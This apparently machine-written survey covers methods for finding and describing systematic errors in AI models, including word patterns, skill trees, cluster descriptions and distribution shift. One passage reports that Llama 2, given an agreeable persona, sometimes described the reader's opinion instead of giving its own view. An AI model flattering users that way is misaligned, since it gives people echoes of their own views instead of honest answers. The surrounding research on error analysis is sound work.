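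A candidate word or combination must also pass Fisher's exact test, which adds up the probabilities P(*k*) of all splits at least as uneven as the observed one. PREMISE rejects the candidate unless this total is below 0.01.

For single words, Fisher's test is the less strict of the two requirements. In the example, a word in 60 questions would pass it with about 20 errors, but would need about 27 to offset the 17 extra bits. The test matters more for combinations, because words that usually occur together, such as "New" and "York", can take fewer bits to describe as a unit even if they have nothing to do with errors. Fisher's test removes such pairs.

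A threshold of 0.01 would be too lenient on its own, because up to 100 of every 10,000 words unrelated to the errors would pass by chance. *A Tutorial on Statistically Sound Pattern Discovery* (2017) describes techniques for limiting false finds when a program evaluates so many patterns. In PREMISE, much of that protection comes from counting the bits needed to name the words.

Very small samples can't pass Fisher's test. In the toy example about ducks and roosters, two questions drawn at random would both be ones the model got wrong in 3 of 10 cases, so the test rejects the pattern "how, many" despite its precision of 100%.

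### Recovering planted patterns

Nobody knows the true list of patterns in a real model's errors, so Hedderich and colleagues planted patterns in artificial data and checked which methods found them. They compared PREMISE with more than ten other methods, some of which did not finish a single run in 12 hours. The seven that did finish performed poorly, often returning thousands of patterns when only a few existed. PREMISE recovered the planted patterns even when the data was noisy, the vocabulary ran to thousands of words and one label was much more common than the other. *Understanding and Mitigating Classification Errors Through Interpretable Token Patterns* (Hedderich, Klakow and colleagues, 2023) briefly summarises these results without adding new experiments, and introduces PyPremise, a Python library for running the method with a few lines of code.

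Planted word patterns favour PREMISE because it assumes patterns of that kind. These results show that it can find such patterns when they exist, but not that real errors follow them.

### Questions about pictures

Hedderich and colleagues then applied PREMISE to two models that answer questions about pictures, Visual7W and LXMERT. Both were among the best of their time but still made many mistakes. The table lists some of the patterns associated with Visual7W's errors.

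| Words in the pattern | Example question |
|---|---|
| how, many | how many elephants are there |
| what, and one of color, colors, colour | what color is the bench |
| on, top, of | what is on the top of the cake |
| left, to | what can be seen to the left |
| on, wall, hanging | what is hanging on the wall |
| how, does, look | how does the woman look |
| what, does, and one of say, like, think, know, want | what does the sign say |

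Most of these are easy to interpret as trouble with counting, colour or position. The last is less clear because it covers questions that require different skills, such as reading in "What does the sign say?" and guessing an animal's intentions in "What does the dog want?" PREMISE grouped the verbs because they fill the same place in a question, so the pattern alone doesn't show that the model can't read.

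LXMERT, the newer model, shared some of these patterns but not the one for colour. Counting has remained difficult for much newer systems. *GroundCount* (2026) tested small vision-language models, which take both pictures and text as input, and found that they answered 64.0% to 74.7% of counting questions correctly. On average, their accuracy on counting was 15.0 percentage points lower than on recognising objects and 15.8 points lower than on identifying objects' attributes.

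The pattern "how, many" would still find these errors, but it wouldn't show why the model miscounts. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) lists several possible causes, including clutter, objects that hide one another, failure to tell objects apart, and mistakes in turning visual information into words. All of them can occur with the same question. *GroundCount* also found that counting accuracy rose to between 79.8% and 87.9% on AI-generated images, a difference that no pattern in the question's words could capture.

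PREMISE also finds patterns that go with right answers, and two of these revealed weaknesses in the Visual7W data that an analysis limited to errors would have missed. When a question asked who took a photo, the expected answer was nearly always "photographer", so a model could get it right without looking at the picture. For questions containing "clock" and "time", the expected answer was usually a marker for an unknown word, because most times of day were missing from the model's vocabulary. The model was scored as correct when it produced this marker instead of a time.

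### A name recogniser on unfamiliar text

The second case concerned the name-marking system whose errors PREMISE described with 190 patterns and Anchors with about 4,100. It had learned from CoNLL03, a collection of news articles, and reached an F1 of 0.93 on that kind of text. On OntoNotes, a more varied collection, F1 fell to 0.61. (F1 here measures how well the system finds names.)

PREMISE's patterns pointed to three problems. The two collections differ in how their text is prepared, for instance in how certain symbols are written. They also follow different conventions about what to label as a name. Finally, some names in OntoNotes are unlabelled, so the system is counted as wrong when it correctly marks them. Only the differences in preparation clearly involve unfamiliar input. The different conventions change the correct answer for the same input, and the missing labels are errors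 in the reference data. Part of the fall from 0.93 to 0.61 is therefore a poor measure of how well the system recognises names.

To check whether the patterns were useful, Hedderich and colleagues trained the system further on OntoNotes sentences. Training on sentences that contained the error patterns raised F1 to 0.67, compared with 0.62 for randomly chosen sentences. The patterns helped select better training data, although the gain recovers only about a fifth of the loss.

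This experiment doesn't show how much the patterns themselves contributed, because any method that picks sentences the system gets wrong might do better than a random choice. A fairer comparison would be to train on misread sentences chosen without looking for patterns. The patterns also let a developer see that some errors call for better preparation of the text or a corrected answer key instead of more training, a benefit this comparison wouldn't measure.

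### What a set of words leaves out

PREMISE treats a text as a bag of words, recording which words occur but not their order. "The food was good, not bad" and "The food was bad, not good" therefore have the same representation. If a model that rates reviews always gets the first right and the second wrong, PREMISE cannot find a word pattern that separates them.

Word order also affects what a word means. The pattern "left, to" matches "What can be seen to the left?", but it would also match "What is left to eat?", where "left" doesn't refer to position. Readers therefore have to look at the matched questions before deciding what a pattern stands for.

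PREMISE's pattern language also can't require that a word be absent, as MMD's rules over feature values can, so it can't express "contains 'how' but not 'many'". And it covers only meanings that come with characteristic words. If a model fails on sarcastic reviews, which may use the same words as sincere praise, PREMISE will find nothing or pick out a word that happens to be common in sarcasm.

Other methods use richer features. The GrASP algorithm, which Lertvittayakumjorn, Choshen and colleagues turned into a public library in *GrASP*, builds patterns from linguistic attributes as well as words. These attributes include a word's part of speech, its grammatical relation to other words and its hypernyms, which are broader terms such as "bird" for "duck". With the hypernym "bird", one pattern could cover a model's miscounts of ducks, roosters and geese. Users can also add their own attributes.

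PREMISE could also use such attributes, since it accepts any feature that is either present or absent. An analyst could add "contains a negated adjective" as if it were another word, but would have to think of that feature first, as with MMD's features.

### Comparing prompts and models

PREMISE needs only two groups of texts, which don't have to be right and wrong answers. *What's the Difference?* (Hedderich, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses it to compare what language models write when someone changes the prompt or replaces the model. In this approach, called Spotlight, a user generates many outputs under each condition, PREMISE finds the word patterns that are more common in one group, and the user reads the matching texts to see what changed. The user needs many outputs because a language model usually picks its words partly at random, so two answers to the same prompt will differ anyway.

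The researchers tested PREMISE on generated text in which they had planted known differences. The simplest test used two groups of stories about doctors. Half of the doctors were men in one group, and more than half were men in the other. PREMISE succeeded if it reported any pronoun that indicated gender. The table shows its results alongside the probability, calculated with Fisher's test, that a difference in the doctors' gender at least that large would arise by chance.

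| Stories per group | Share of male doctors | Probability by chance | PREMISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% and 60% | 20% | missed it |
| 100 | 50% and 70% | 0.6% | found it |
| 10 | 50% and 80% | 35% | missed it |
| 50 | 50% and 80% | 0.3% | found it |

PREMISE missed the difference only when the evidence was too weak to pass the 1% threshold. A simple word-counting method called c-tf-idf found the pronouns in all four cases, but it applies no significance test and always returns a fixed number of words, so its success is less informative than it looks. In a second test, where the difference was between formal and informal emails, its top four words were "to", "you", "and" and "your".

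The email test was much harder because the planted phrases were up to ten words long. PREMISE's F1 was 0.37, and every other method that could handle the data scored zero. Most of PREMISE's misses were partial finds. For example, it returned "hope, email, finds, well" for "I hope this email finds you well", which counted as a miss because it left out "I" and "you". When any overlap with a planted phrase counted as a find, precision was about 0.9 and recall about 0.7. In a third test, with positive and negative adjectives in film reviews, PREMISE found frequent differences but missed many of the rarer ones.

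The researchers also asked language models to find the differences. GPT-4o identified the difference in pronouns between two groups of ten stories, but with 50 stories per group, the request exceeded the account's limit on text sent per minute. Because this limit came from the service rather than the model's ability, the comparison gives little evidence of what a current model could do with the same task.

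Spotlight found effects that few people would have thought to look for. When Llama 2 wrote short stories about a day in the life of a doctor, 73% of the doctors whose gender was clear were women. When asked for a story about "Dr. Smith", it wrote about a man in 499 of 500 stories. Spotlight revealed this change through the pattern "He, he". The surname alone cannot explain it. Of the original 500 stories, 318 already contained the name Smith, and at least 178 of those were about a woman, so something about having the name in the prompt made the difference.

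Replacing the model also changed the stories. By the paper's counts, the share of women in stories prompted with "Dr. Li" rose from 44% under Llama 2 to 79% under Llama 3.1. (The main text gives the starting point as 56%, but that is the share of men.) After an upgrade from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o mini, 61% of the stories about Dr. Li mentioned oatmeal for breakfast, up from none. In stories about a Kenyan farmer, more than 60% of the protagonists were named Juma after the same upgrade, whereas the older model had used a variety of names.

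One pattern, "You, you, believe", described a real failure in Llama 2, which the researchers had told to take on an agreeable personality and say whether a statement was true. The pattern led them to 41 answers out of 500 in which the model described the reader's opinion instead of giving its own. Nobody had marked these as errors beforehand. At a rate of 8%, someone reading ten answers would have a 43% chance of seeing none of them.

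A study with 50 participants suggests that people need help spotting systematic differences between texts. Each participant compared two groups of ten very short texts. Without a pattern to guide them, fewer than 60% noticed that the doctors' gender differed between the groups, and only 25% noticed that farmers in Kansas and Kenya grew different crops. The crops were the only systematic difference in the farming texts, but 54% reported others. Showing participants the correct pattern raised their success rate, especially for the crops, but a real analysis would also produce unhelpful patterns.

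Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Token Signatures of Code*, made a similar comparison for programs written by ten language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model wrote two sets of 1,000 programs for each of 22 machine-learning tasks. They counted how often the 500 most frequent words occurred in each program and trained a decision tree on these counts to tell two sets of programs apart. On held-out programs, the tree was highly accurate when the sets came from different models, but did no better than guessing when both came from the same model.

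A single word was sometimes enough to tell two models' programs apart. "exist_ok", an option that stops Python from reporting an error if a folder already exists, occurred in 21,922 of 22,000 programs by GPT-5.2 and in 20 of 22,000 by GPT-4o. The best clue for telling Claude from OpenAI's o3 was "print", the command for displaying text, which Claude used 22 times per program on average. PREMISE records only whether a word is present, not how often it occurs, so it would miss much of this difference if nearly every program prints something.

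Neither this study nor Spotlight's story comparisons show which outputs are better. GPT-5.2 tends to create folders, which might prevent crashes, but Wang and colleagues didn't compare programs that ran with programs that failed. If they grouped the programs that way, the same decision-tree method would describe errors.

The researchers tested whether a pattern could help correct a habit. They added an instruction to Claude's prompt to keep printed output to a minimum, and the new programs contained so few "print" commands that the tree could tell them from the old ones with 100% accuracy. To find out what else had changed, they removed the most informative word, retrained the tree, and repeated this until no words were left. They then added up how far the tree's accuracy was from 50% at each step, which gives at most 250 for 500 words. Comparing two runs with the same prompt gave a score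 of 1.0, while comparing the old and new prompts gave 106.3.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the instruction also changed other coding habits. But deleting a "print" command also deletes its message, so if the tree counted every word in the program, the words in those messages would still distinguish the old programs after "print" itself was gone. One of their word-counting methods skips print statements, and repeating the comparison with it would show whether Claude had also changed how it solved the tasks.

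## Error groups described in natural language

PREMISE, the method by Hedderich and colleagues for finding word patterns, can only group errors that have words in common. For example, finding a tower's height from its shadow and finding how far a ship has drifted off course may both require trigonometry, but the two problems need not share any words that indicate this. To group such problems, a program can compare the meanings of the texts using embeddings, which can represent whole texts as well as single words. The program computes an embedding for each text and groups texts with similar embeddings into clusters. A language model then generates a phrase describing what texts from each cluster have in common.

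Describing error groups in natural language doesn't require anyone to think of features in advance, and the descriptions are easy to read. However, a clear description may still fit its group badly, so it needs testing before anyone relies on it.

### From slices of a table to descriptions

The approach comes from slice discovery, the search for subsets of data, or slices, on which a model does badly. SliceFinder (2019) and SliceLine (2021) looked for slices in tables, while GEORGE (2020) and Spotlight (2022) used embeddings. GEORGE clustered the examples within each class. Spotlight, which is unrelated to the prompt-comparison method of the same name, searched for dense regions where a model's loss was high. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) point out in *CB-SLICE* that these methods find slices without explaining why the model fails on them.

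Domino (2022) added descriptions to error groups using CLIP, a model that places pictures and text in the same embedding space. It clustered pictures with similar mispredictions, then retrieved the phrases closest to each cluster. Later methods have a language model write the description, so it can cover anything the model can put into words.

### A tree of skills

*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to the errors of language models. For example, on MATH, a set of competition math problems, GPT-4o mini (2024) correctly answered 75.1% of the problems about combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1% of those about "analyzing geometric relationships using trigonometric principles".

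EvalTree finds such differences by sorting all the questions in a benchmark into a tree of skills, in four stages:

1. GPT-4o mini reads each question with its solution and writes a phrase for the skill it requires, leaving out the details of the question.
2. Another model turns each phrase into an embedding. EvalTree therefore compares the skills that questions need and not their wording.
3. A clustering algorithm called K-means divides the phrases into groups, then divides each group again, and so on down to single questions.
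4. GPT-4o mini describes each group by summarising the descriptions of its subgroups, working up from the single questions to the whole benchmark.

K-means needs to know how many clusters to make. EvalTree tries every number from 2 to 10 and keeps the division with the highest silhouette score. For one phrase, let *a* be its average distance to the others in its cluster and *b* its average distance to those in the nearest other cluster. Its score is

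*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*),

and the score of a division is the average over all phrases. A score near 1 means tight clusters that lie far apart, while a negative score means that many phrases are closer to another cluster than to their own. If no division of a group has a positive score, EvalTree stops dividing it.

EvalTree builds its tree without using the model's errors, so researchers can reuse one tree for many models. But it can only find error patterns that match the skills in the tree. For example, if a model fails whenever a problem contains very large numbers, its errors may be spread over the whole tree, with no group standing out.

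### How specific a description should be

Once the tree exists, EvalTree looks for groups where the model's accuracy is below a threshold chosen by the user. A small group can have a low score by chance, so EvalTree applies a binomial test. Suppose the threshold is 60% and the model gets 17 of 40 questions right. If its true accuracy were 60%, the probability of 17 or fewer right answers would be

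P(*X* ≤ 17) = Σ C(40, *i*) × 0.6^*i* × 0.4^(40 − *i*), summed over *i* from 0 to 17,

which is 1.9%. EvalTree requires less than 5%, so this group passes. It would also pass with 18 right answers (3.9%) but not with 19 (7.4%). A group of five questions, the smallest that EvalTree accepts, passes at this threshold only if the model gets all five wrong.

EvalTree needs a rule besides the test to choose which level of the tree to report. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, a model scores low on "algebra" as a whole, but does well on the four basic operations and badly on abstract algebra, so reporting "algebra" would hide the real weakness. EvalTree therefore reports a group only if each of its direct subgroups with at least 20 questions also passes the test. Otherwise, it examines the subgroups.

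For example, suppose the 40 questions are about algebra, with 20 on each of the two subtopics. The percentages in the table are the probabilities from the binomial test.

| 17 right answers in total | Four operations | Abstract algebra | Reported weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven split | 14 right (87%) | 3 right (0.005%) | abstract algebra |
| Nearly even split | 9 right (13%) | 8 right (5.7%) | none at either level |

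In the first case, the rule works as intended. In the second, the model is weak on both subtopics, and the evidence for algebra as a whole is just as strong as before. But each subgroup is too small to pass, so EvalTree reports neither algebra nor its parts, unless a smaller group inside them passes. With a cut-off of 20, if there were 19 questions on the four operations and 21 on abstract algebra, EvalTree would ignore the result for the four operations and report "algebra" even in the uneven case.

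Users may need to make the search stricter by lowering the threshold, because EvalTree does not correct for the number of groups it tests.

*PROMPT2BOX* (2026) takes another approach to the problem of levels by representing each prompt as a box, so the box for a specific prompt can lie inside the box for a more general one. An ordinary embedding represents a prompt as a single point, which can show that two prompts are similar but not that one is a special case of the other. The paper measures how consistent a model's scores are among neighbouring prompts, compared with a random baseline. Boxes improved on the baseline more than points did for GPT-4 (18.0% against 6.2%), but less for Falcon-40B (7.9% against 11.1%).

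### Testing the named weaknesses

Zeng and colleagues compared EvalTree with two other methods. TextDiff has GPT-4o list 20 possible weaknesses based on 50 questions that the evaluated model failed and 50 that it solved. TextDiff then keeps the weaknesses for which the evaluated model has the lowest accuracy on matching questions. QualEval has GPT-4o mini reduce the benchmark to a flat list of 20 skills and rate how relevant each skill is to each question. QualEval then assigns every question to two skills and reports the skills with the lowest accuracy.

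The first test used held-out questions. GPT-4o mini decided which of them matched each named weakness, and the researchers measured the model's accuracy on the matches. EvalTree's weaknesses consistently had the lowest accuracy, both on MATH and on WildChat, a collection of real requests to a chatbot. (For WildChat, the measure was how often a judge model preferred one model's answers to another's.)

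The weakness descriptions generated for Llama 3.1 8B on MATH varied in usefulness. The model's overall accuracy was 48.7%, but it was only 16.7% on questions matching EvalTree's description about polynomial equations with complex roots. QualEval listed "employing logical reasoning and problem-solving strategies" as a weakness, which could apply to almost any mathematics problem, and accuracy on the matching questions was 48.9%. TextDiff listed matrices and determinants, but the model answered 60% of the matching questions correctly. One of EvalTree's descriptions, about different numeral systems, was also less useful, since accuracy on the matching questions was 46.5%, close to the overall figure.

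For the second test, Zeng and colleagues planted ten weaknesses, such as using prime factorization to solve divisibility problems, in the results of an imaginary model. The model had a 70% chance of solving an unaffected question, and each planted weakness that applied to a question multiplied that chance by a fixed factor. With a factor of 0.2, the chance fell to 14% for one weakness and 2.8% for two. The table shows how well ten descriptions from each method recovered the planted weaknesses on MATH. Precision is the share of a description's matching questions that had a planted weakness, averaged over the descriptions. Recall is the share of a planted weakness's questions that the descriptions matched, averaged over the weaknesses.

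| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvalTree | 0.706 | 0.808 | 0.754 |
| TextDiff | 0.479 | 0.945 | 0.636 |
| QualEval | 0.349 | 0.998 | 0.518 |

QualEval's descriptions were so broad that they covered almost all the affected questions, but about two-thirds of the questions they matched were unaffected. EvalTree described one planted weakness, the use of Vieta's formulas (which relate a polynomial's coefficients to its roots), almost exactly, while the other methods reported only trouble with polynomials or equations in general. EvalTree also did best on WildChat. As with the patterns planted for PREMISE, success on this test does not show that real errors follow skills as neatly as the planted ones do.

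The third test was whether the descriptions help improve a model. GPT-4o mini wrote 128 training questions, with answers, about the weaknesses described. Training on these questions raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on MATH from 48.70% to 52.42%, about two and a half times the gain from questions written for "general mathematical reasoning". On DS-1000, a set of data-science programming problems, DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B's accuracy rose from 29.20% to 36.90%. Questions guided by TextDiff and QualEval helped less.

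The choice of tree mattered on one of the two benchmarks, DS-1000. Accuracy there was only 33.36% with a tree built by a different clustering algorithm, which always splits a group in two. On MATH, the same algorithm gave 52.88%, slightly more than the standard tree.

It is less clear that the descriptions themselves caused the improvement. GPT-4o mini also received five example questions whenever it wrote a new one. These came from the weak group for EvalTree and from the whole benchmark for the general strategy, so the examples alone might have produced much of the gain. Separating the two effects would require giving GPT-4o mini examples from the weak group without a description.

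### What a description adds to the examples

*DISCERN* (Menon and Srivastava, 2024) makes this comparison for text classifiers. The method clusters a classifier's validation examples by meaning and selects the clusters with above-average error rates. GPT-3.5 Turbo writes a description of each selected cluster, and a second model, Mixtral, checks which examples inside and outside the cluster fit it. If the description fits too few examples inside or too many outside, the method gives GPT-3.5 Turbo the mismatched examples to revise the description, up to five times.

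The table shows the accuracy of DistilBERT, a small classifier, after training on 1,000 additional examples written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. TREC involves sorting questions by type, AG News involves sorting news articles by topic, and the third task involves judging the sentiment of tweets about Covid.

| Basis for the new examples | TREC | AG News | Covid tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new examples | 58.48% | 75.80% | 47.68% |
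| Examples from the cluster | 78.04% | 80.68% | 48.08% |
| First description | 78.98% | 80.96% | 48.60% |
| Revised description | 79.21% | 83.44% | 49.06% |

On TREC, imitating examples from the weak clusters gives 19.6 of the 20.7 points of improvement, so the description adds only 1.1 points. On AG News, the revised description adds a statistically significant 2.8 points. The gains on Covid tweets are small with every method.

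How much revision helps also depends on which model writes the description. When GPT-4 Turbo replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo, accuracy on AG News was 86.44% with the first descriptions and 86.85% with the revised ones. On TREC, the first descriptions did better, at 81.12% compared with 79.62% for the revised ones. Stronger models seem to need less correction, and current models are much stronger than either of these.

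Descriptions may be more useful to people than to a program that generates training data. In a small user study by Menon and Srivastava, participants recognised new members of an error group 79.2% of the time when given a description and 62.5% when given examples.

### When a fluent description does not fit

A method can succeed at finding a group of errors but fail at describing it, or the reverse, so *Towards Automated Error Discovery* (2025), a study of mistakes in conversations with chatbots, evaluates the two tasks separately. It has Llama 3.1 8B write a definition for each newly found type of error, with three definitions of known types as a guide.

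EvalTree's analysis of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer, produced a misleading description of one group of requests: "Facilitating inclusive, ethical, and strategic communication and engagement across diverse and sensitive contexts". Among 64 models, the small and much weaker Zephyr-7B and Alpaca 13B ranked well above GPT-4 on this group, largely because of how people voted. An automatic filter flagged 19.5% of the requests as toxic, compared with 4.7% on the whole site. When only one of the two answers was toxic, voters preferred it in 86.8% of cases, often because the other model had refused to answer. Zeng and colleagues discovered this by reading the requests, since the description gave no sign of it. Someone who read only the description might conclude that GPT-4 is bad at tactful communication.

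A second model can test how well a description fits a cluster by judging, one text at a time, whether the description applies. Menon and Srivastava accept a description if it applies to more than 80% of the examples in the cluster and less than 20% of those outside. Because a cluster is usually a small part of the data, a description can pass this test even when most of its matches lie outside the cluster. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 examples form a cluster in which half of the predictions are wrong, and that 10% of the predictions on the other 950 are wrong. A description that matches 42 examples inside the cluster and 180 outside would pass, although 81% of its matches lie outside. If the errors are spread evenly within each group, about 39 of the 222 matches would be mispredictions. The description's precision would then be 18%, which is much closer to the overall error rate of 12% than to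 the cluster's 50%. Checking precision on all matching examples would reveal the problem.

The check becomes circular if the same model writes the description and decides what matches it. Zeng and colleagues used GPT-4o mini for both. If it applies a term like "recursive relationships" in an unusual way, it will do so both when naming the group and when finding matching questions, and the match will look good. Their test on MATH still has an independent part, because reference answers determine whether Llama solved a problem. The test therefore shows that the descriptions, as GPT-4o mini applies them, pick out hard questions, but not whether a person would pick the same ones. On WildChat, GPT-4o mini also judged which answer was better, so the test there lacks this independent part.

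Using a different model for the check helps, so Menon and Srivastava used Mixtral. But they picked it over other models because it agreed best with GPT-4 Turbo on examples from ten clusters, and they relied on earlier evidence that GPT-4's judgements match people's. Having people label a sample of matches would test the fit directly.

Zeng and colleagues also tested the groups in a way that doesn't require anyone to read the descriptions. They placed held-out questions in the tree by comparing embeddings, and accuracy in the weak groups was generally below the chosen threshold. This is good evidence that the groups are real, but it doesn't show whether the descriptions are right.

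*TRUE* (2026), which studies how language models reason, tests the description of an error group by changing the problems. After a model names a condition that seems to cause errors, the researchers add that condition to problems that the tested model solved and remove it from problems that it failed. They recompute the correct answer if the change affects it. If the description is right, errors should appear when the condition is added and disappear when it is removed. A description that only matches the group's topic would fail this test.

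Konforti and colleagues object more generally to descriptions written by a separate model, which may reflect that model's biases and explain little about why the analysed model fails. They work with image classifiers that first predict concepts, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry" for a skin lesion, and then base the diagnosis on those predictions. They can then trace an error to the concepts the classifier got wrong. An ordinary language model has no such intermediate step, so its errors can't be traced this way.

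### Grouping questions by how models fail

EvalTree groups questions by the skill they need, but a model can fail at the same skill in several ways. *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore groups errors by both the question and the mistake. GPT-5.2 describes how each wrong answer differs from the correct one, and an embedding model processes this description together with the question. The clustering algorithm HDBSCAN then groups errors that lie in dense regions and leaves isolated ones ungrouped. To name a cluster, a language model receives a few errors from its centre and a few from its edge. Each error from the edge is paired with a similar question that the tested model answered correctly. These pairs are meant to show where the problem stops, so that the description does not become too broad.

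ProbeLLM uses GPT-5.2 to write new questions instead of relying on a fixed set. GPT-5.2 establishes the answers using web search and Python. The search alternates between exploring new topics and varying questions that have already caused errors. Huang and colleagues tested 12 models, including Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek-V3.2, both from 2025. When the search started from questions in the general-knowledge test MMLU, Grok got 47% of the new questions wrong and DeepSeek 36%. Because the search targets failures, these percentages are a poor measure of how often the models fail in ordinary use.

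The table compares the groups that Huang and colleagues found in errors on existing benchmarks with those that ProbeLLM found.

| Model | Groups, existing benchmarks | Average size | Groups, ProbeLLM | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4 | 30.3 | 10 | 10.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 114.0 | 11 | 13.6 |
| Ministral 14B | 6 | 25.0 | 18 | 10.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 60.3 | 19 | 12.6 |

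Huang and colleagues take the larger number of groups as a sign that ProbeLLM finds more kinds of failure. Part of the difference may come from how it searches, because several variations on one failed question will lie close together in the embedding space and can easily form a small cluster. Models with higher error rates also had more groups (a correlation of 0.86), which the researchers interpret as greater diversity of failure. But ProbeLLM's groups contain 11 to 14 errors on average for all four models in the table, so a model with twice as many errors would have about twice as many groups even if its errors were no more diverse.

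The clustering left 31.7% of Grok's errors and 50.5% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's errors outside any group. A list of named weaknesses can therefore look complete while covering only about half of a model's errors, so it should include a figure for recall.

*FailureScope* (2026) first groups tasks by which models fail on them, without using the text. It covers 1,253 hard tasks and 18 models, and treats two tasks as similar if the same models fail on both. The clusters contain tasks from different benchmarks, and the paper concludes that failure patterns are a better basis for grouping than the wording of the tasks. The clusters overlap heavily, with a silhouette score of only 0.12 to 0.14, and one contains 278 tasks. Still, the structure is not random, since 1,000 random rearrangements of the results had an average score of −0.085 and none scored close to the real results.

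That comparison rules out chance, but not the simpler explanation that some tasks are harder than others for every model. This alone would make the results of similarly hard tasks look alike. Showing that the clusters represent different kinds of failure would require rearranged data that also preserves how many models fail on each task.

### Starting from a description or from a known slice

A description is less likely to fit its group badly if it is written before the group is assembled. In *Searching the Internet for Challenging Benchmarks at Scale*, Xu, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had a language model divide five broad subjects, such as business and law, into about 3,200 specific topics. For each topic they tried, a program retrieved English texts from the web, and three systems translated them into Czech, Chinese, German and Ukrainian. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the translations, and they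 defined a topic's difficulty as 100 minus its average score.

Testing every topic thoroughly would take a lot of resources, so the program sometimes tried a new topic and otherwise took another text from the hardest topic so far, up to a limit. It found topics nearly as hard as the hardest available, using 6% of the resources needed for a full evaluation. The hardest was the distinction between prison and jail, with a difficulty of 39.5. The hardest category in three existing translation benchmarks had a difficulty of 17.3, even though its texts were much longer.

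Gemini was both one of the translators and the judge, so the difficulty might have come from its own quirks. To rule this out, Xu and colleagues also scored the translations with MetricX, a quality measure that does not depend on Gemini. Difficulty measured by MetricX rose from 8.0 to 12.7 as the search progressed. EvalTree's test on WildChat has no such independent check.

The results of Xu and colleagues also cast some doubt on clustering by topic. They tried to save effort by skipping topics that shared keywords with topics already found to be easy. This did no better than the simpler search, which suggests that similar topics often differ in difficulty. A cluster of similar questions may therefore contain a few very hard ones among many easy ones, and its average accuracy will hide them.

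People can also decide which errors belong together. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, start from an error such as GPT-5's answer that Montreal is further north than London. A person might suspect that the model treats colder cities as more northern. A program could then propose a similar error, such as GPT-5's wrong answer that a move from Ulaanbaatar to Paris leads south, and ask the person whether it is the same kind of mistake. Each reply helps the program find further cases, so people need to label only the examples it is least sure about.

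Zhang and colleagues tested this on online comments labelled for toxicity, using slices that human annotators had already marked. The program used Llama 3.1 8B's internal representations of each comment, so this version requires access to a model's internals, though not necessarily those of the model that made the errors. For a slice called "disagree", the program identified members with 85.8% accuracy after seeing 250 of the 12,504 available labels. Choosing the most uncertain examples to label worked better than choosing at random.

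Slices with characteristic words, such as comments about women or Christians, needed only a few hundred labels. With a simpler classifier, results for the "disagree" and "sad" slices barely improved within the first 1,000 labels. The experiment shows how few labels a program can need to find more members of a slice that people already recognise. Finding a slice that nobody has thought of is harder, and a person who confirms each member still has to notice what the errors have in common.

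## How a change in the data raises the error rate

The methods described so far find groups of errors in one set of examples. A model in use keeps receiving new examples, and if these differ from the earlier ones, its error rate can rise even though the model has not changed. The cause may be a change in the inputs or in the right answers.

Let *X* stand for an input and *Y* for its right answer. The distribution of the data then has two parts. P(*X*) describes how often each input occurs, and P(*Y* | *X*) describes how likely each answer is to be the right one for a given input. Multiplying them gives the distribution of inputs and answers together:

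P(*X*, *Y*) = P(*X*) × P(*Y* | *X*).

A covariate shift changes P(*X*) but not P(*Y* | *X*). For example, if a shop uses a language model to answer customers' questions, more customers may start writing in Spanish. A concept shift changes P(*Y* | *X*). If the shop shortens its return period from 30 days to 14, the right answer to "Can I return this after three weeks?" changes from yes to no.

Under a pure covariate shift, the model does as well as before on any given input, and its error rate rises only because difficult inputs have become more common. Under a concept shift, answers that used to be right become wrong. Many real changes combine the two. When the name recogniser was moved from CoNLL03 to OntoNotes, for example, both the formatting and the rules about what to label as a name changed.

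### What "out-of-distribution" leaves open

Researchers call data out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different source than the training data. The term is vague unless they specify which property differs, and from which data.

*CodeS* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) compares several such properties. Its models classify programs by which task from a fixed list they solve. The researchers held out for testing programs by certain programmers, the newest programs, those with unusual tokens, and those with unusual syntax trees (diagrams of a program's grammatical structure). The table shows the results on Python programs for 75 tasks. The CNN is a network trained only on this classification, while CodeBERT was pretrained on six programming languages. "Similar" means test programs from the same source as the training data.

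| What differs in the held-out programs | CNN, similar | CNN, held-out | CodeBERT, similar | CodeBERT, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random choice) | 96.9% | 97.0% | 98.4% | 98.3% |
| Programmer | 96.5% | 96.5% | 98.3% | 98.5% |
| Date | 97.5% | 92.6% | 98.1% | 99.4% |
| Tokens | 97.5% | 61.0% | 98.5% | 96.9% |
| Syntax tree | 97.0% | 71.2% | 99.5% | 87.0% |

Every choice except the random one is out-of-distribution in some sense, but the CNN's accuracy loss ranges from almost nothing to 36 points. Knowing which property changed isn't always enough to predict the loss. On a different collection of Python programs, which covers 800 tasks, the CNN lost 10 points on programs by new programmers and only 0.1 on programs with unusual syntax trees.

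The effect also depends on which data the new inputs differ from. The CNN lost 36 points on programs with unusual tokens, but CodeBERT lost less than two, probably because many of these tokens had appeared in its pretraining data. The held-out programs differ from the examples used to train the classifier, but they may not differ from CodeBERT's pretraining data.

It is often impossible to tell whether an input is new to a large language model. The pretraining data may be secret, and even published data are too vast to read, while a search for exact matches will miss a paraphrase. Arakelyan, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Distributional Shifts in Large Language Models for Code Analysis*, could not rule out that Codex had learned from their test programs, because OpenAI has not disclosed the model's training data. Weyssow, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *On the Usage of Continual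 Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, avoided the problem by pretraining their own models from scratch. The DataAlchemy experiments go further by using artificial training data whose contents are fully known.

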